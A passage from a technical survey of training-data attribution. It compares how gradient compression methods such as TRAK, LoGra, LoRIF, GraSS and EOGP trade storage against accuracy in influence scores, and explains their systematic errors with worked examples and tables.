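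The positive result is also weaker than it sounds, because its strong influences occur when a query is identical to a training example, and a search for matching text or pixels would find those too. People use attribution for queries that are only partly similar to a training example. In the theory, influence for these queries shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of features, and separation holds only if that correlation is strong enough.

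Better evidence comes from an experiment on language models. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short texts and picked 50 facts it had learned. For each fact, they removed the 500 texts with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34 percentage points. Removing a similar number of texts chosen by BM25, a keyword search, reduced accuracy by no more than 17 points, even though BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact. The texts that TRAK ranked highest therefore did affect the model, even if their exact order contained errors.

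Large networks violate several of the theory's assumptions. They usually have more parameters than training examples, and the eigenvalues of their curvature matrices span many orders of magnitude. Tong and colleagues outline a version with damping for $d>n$ but do not extend the main theorems to it. The $d$ in $\sqrt{k/d}$ should not be read as the parameter count of a large network, because the effect of projection depends on how many dimensions the gradients span. In the example with perpendicular gradients, the matching score fell by a factor of $k/n$ however many parameters the model had. With damping, the relevant number is the effective dimension. The pattern still carries over: for small $k$ in that example, matching scores grow like $k$ and spurious ones like $\sqrt k$.

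### Two-sided projection and low-rank storage

Storage becomes a problem for language models, because attribution methods have to keep one compressed gradient per training example for future queries. LoGra compresses each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, using the Kronecker-structured projection of the previous section. This projection saves memory but needs more numbers per gradient for the same worst-case guarantee. LoGra also inverts the curvature matrix layer by layer, which drops the cross-layer blocks.

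*LoRIF* adds two compression steps to LoGra. For a GPT2-small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, projection that shrinks each dimension fourfold still leaves a 192 by 768 gradient, with 147,456 entries. LoRIF stores the closest rank-1 matrix instead, as two vectors with 960 numbers in total. The curvature matrix for those 147,456 dimensions would take 87 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so LoRIF keeps only its leading eigenvectors.

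Both steps introduce systematic errors. If a projected gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$, its rank-1 version is $\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, and a query that depends only on the second diagonal entry gets a score of zero from this example. Truncating the curvature matrix sets the curvature to zero outside the leading eigenvectors, so gradient components in those directions are multiplied by $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. With damping of 0.01, a discarded direction with curvature 0.03 gets a multiplier of 100 instead of 25. This truncation therefore overstates influence in low-curvature directions, where projection tends to understate it.

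The paper's bet is that a larger projection stored crudely is better than a small one stored exactly. These are its results on 233,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, with the time to answer 487 queries:

| Method | Reduction per side | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 32 | 0.137 | 35.9 | 16 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 16 | 0.139 | 4.1 | 3 s |
| LoGra | 16 | 0.214 | 143.7 | 56 s |
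| LoRIF, rank 1 | 4 | 0.207 | 16.6 | 26 s |
| LoGra | 8 | 0.312 | 574.9 | 211 s |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 4 | 0.343 | 511.0 | 287 s |
| EK-FAC, no projection | – | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 h |

At low and medium storage, LoRIF matches LoGra with about a ninth of the space. At the highest storage, where LoRIF keeps rank 32, its advantage is small. EK-FAC stores only curvature statistics and recomputes the training gradients for the queries, so it needs little storage but takes 20 hours. Its higher score suggests that projection still lowers scores at these sizes, although the methods also estimate curvature differently, which could contribute to the gap.

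LoGra's LDS rises steadily as the projection grows, with no peak in the tested range. Unlike TRAK, LoGra adds explicit damping, so it can stay regularized as the projection grows. The difference could also come from the models and datasets, since no experiment varied the projection size both with and without damping.

LoRIF had an average rank correlation of 0.40 and LoGra had 0.36 in the single-example removal test described in the first section, on a task with 1,024 training examples. Seed noise lowers both figures.

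For models too large to retrain repeatedly, *LoRIF* reports a tail-patch score, the rise in the probability of a query's answer after one more training step on the highest-ranked examples. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage, while LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. On a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGra 0.18%. The score measures how the finished model responds to seeing an example again, which is closer to what the proximal Bregman response function estimates than to the effect of never having trained on that example.

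### Sparse projections and selected parameters

Projecting a gradient with a dense random matrix of 4,096 rows takes 4,096 multiplications per parameter. GraSS reduces this work by keeping only some entries of each gradient and applying a sparse random matrix to them. If the matrix has one nonzero entry per column, the projection takes one multiplication per retained parameter. But each retained entry then affects only one compressed coordinate, so two large entries that land on the same coordinate can no longer be told apart.

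Selecting parameters without mixing them takes even less computation, but the error depends on how concentrated the gradients are. Suppose we keep a random tenth of the entries and multiply the resulting dot products by ten. If a million parameters contribute similar shares of the true dot product, the estimate will be close. If one parameter contributes all of it, the estimate is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise ten times the true value. A dense projection avoids this dependence because it spreads every entry over all the coordinates.

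For undamped influence scores, though, selection is not inherently worse than projection. The theorem of Hu and colleagues requires only that compression maps no nonzero vector in the range of the curvature matrix to zero. For example, if the training gradients are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, keeping the first two parameters preserves every undamped score between them exactly, but keeping only the first maps the second gradient to zero.

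People often select parameters by layer, using only the last one. Park and colleagues compared this with full gradients, using 100 models in each case:

| Task | All parameters, projected | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of CIFAR-10 | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| Question answering with BERT | 0.589 | 0.195 |

The LDS falls by 62% to 71%. Averaging over 100 models cannot reverse this drop because every model omits the same layers. A random selection across all layers would spread the omissions more evenly, so these figures are evidence against one common choice of layers, not against selection in general.

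### One bit per coordinate in a fitted basis

Random projections do not depend on the training gradients they compress. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) instead ask which $k$ numbers per example would be best for future, unknown queries. Multiplying every gradient by $H_\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $H_\lambda$ is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, turns the influence score into a dot product between a transformed training gradient $\tilde t_i$ and a transformed query gradient.

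If the query can be any vector of length at most 1 after this transformation, the worst error for example $i$ is the length of the part of $\tilde t_i$ that compression loses. Principal component analysis (PCA) minimizes the average square of this length over the training set, so the best choice is the $k$ directions in which the transformed training gradients are largest on average.

PCA on billions of parameters is impractical, so their method, EOGP, approximates it:

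1. Compute EK-FAC for each layer and keep the $m$ directions with the highest fitted curvature, where $m$ is larger than $k$.
2. Run PCA on the transformed training gradients within those $m$ directions and keep the best $k$.
3. Store only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus the average absolute value for the layer.

The second step, PCA, partly corrects EK-FAC's eigenvectors. Heo and colleagues prove that it never loses more of the transformed gradients than projecting onto the leading $k$ EK-FAC directions would. But the transformation still uses EK-FAC's curvature, so PCA cannot correct errors in the inverse or restore cross-layer blocks.

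Keeping only each coordinate's sign and one shared scale loses $1-2/\pi$, or 36%, of the squared length when the coordinates are Gaussian with equal spread. In return, 12 kilobytes hold about 98,000 coordinates instead of 6,000 at half precision. The loss is greater when coordinates differ more in size. For example, $(3,-1,0.5,-0.1)$ becomes $(1.15,-1.15,1.15,-1.15)$, so a query along the first coordinate gets less than half its correct score and a query along the last gets more than eleven times its correct score. These errors partly cancel for a query that depends on many coordinates.

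On GPT-2, where an uncompressed half-precision gradient takes 162 megabytes, Heo and colleagues report that EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF while using a sixteenth of their storage per example. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, EOGP used under 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with other methods that used over 100 times as much. However, this second comparison judged methods against the ranking by uncompressed EK-FAC influence, and EOGP builds its basis and scaling from EK-FAC. The comparison measures how faithfully a method compresses EK-FAC's scores, including their errors.

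### Which errors average out

Random and fitted subspaces fail differently. Take the eigenvalues $1/j^2$ again with damping of 0.0001, and compare a random projection with 100 rows to a basis of the 100 directions with the highest curvature. From the equivalent damping of 0.00042 in the previous section, the multipliers are:

| Curvature | Exact | Random projection, on average | Fitted basis |
|---|---|---|---|
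| 0.01 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1,920 | 5,000 |
| 0.00001 | 9,090 | 2,330 | 0 |

The fitted basis captures influence exactly within the directions it spans and omits the rest. The random projection understates influence in every direction, more so where the curvature is low, but doesn't eliminate any direction's influence completely. It also adds spurious scores whose sign and size depend on the random matrix.

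Averaging over independent projections shrinks those spurious scores. Tong and colleagues estimate that direct averaging over $M$ models reduces the scores of independent pairs by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so separating them from identical pairs takes about as many rows in total, $Mk$, as a single large projection would. Averaging does not correct the understated multipliers, because their average over projections is also too low. It also does not correct the zeros of a fitted basis, or recover the part of a gradient that rank-1 storage discards or the layers that a selection leaves out.

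The fitted basis has a further drawback for queries about rare content, because PCA can discard directions that matter to only a few training examples. With damping of 0.01, dropping the earlier direction, which has curvature 0.0001 and matters to only 5 of 50,000 examples, removes a squared length of $1/0.0101=99$ from each of the five after the transformation. Dropping a direction of curvature 1 that all the examples share removes only 0.99 from each. PCA's objective takes the worst case over queries but averages over training examples, so the rare direction counts for 0.0099 and the common one for 0.99, and PCA discards the rare one first.

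Repeating the computation with a new random matrix takes little compute and measures the random part of the error. Large disagreement between runs means that $k$ is too small or the damping too weak. Agreement is less informative, because all the projections share the same extra damping. A fitted basis would give nearly the same scores every time and leave out the same parts of the gradient. To detect these omissions, a user has to enlarge the basis and check whether the ranking changes, or compute uncompressed scores for a few queries.
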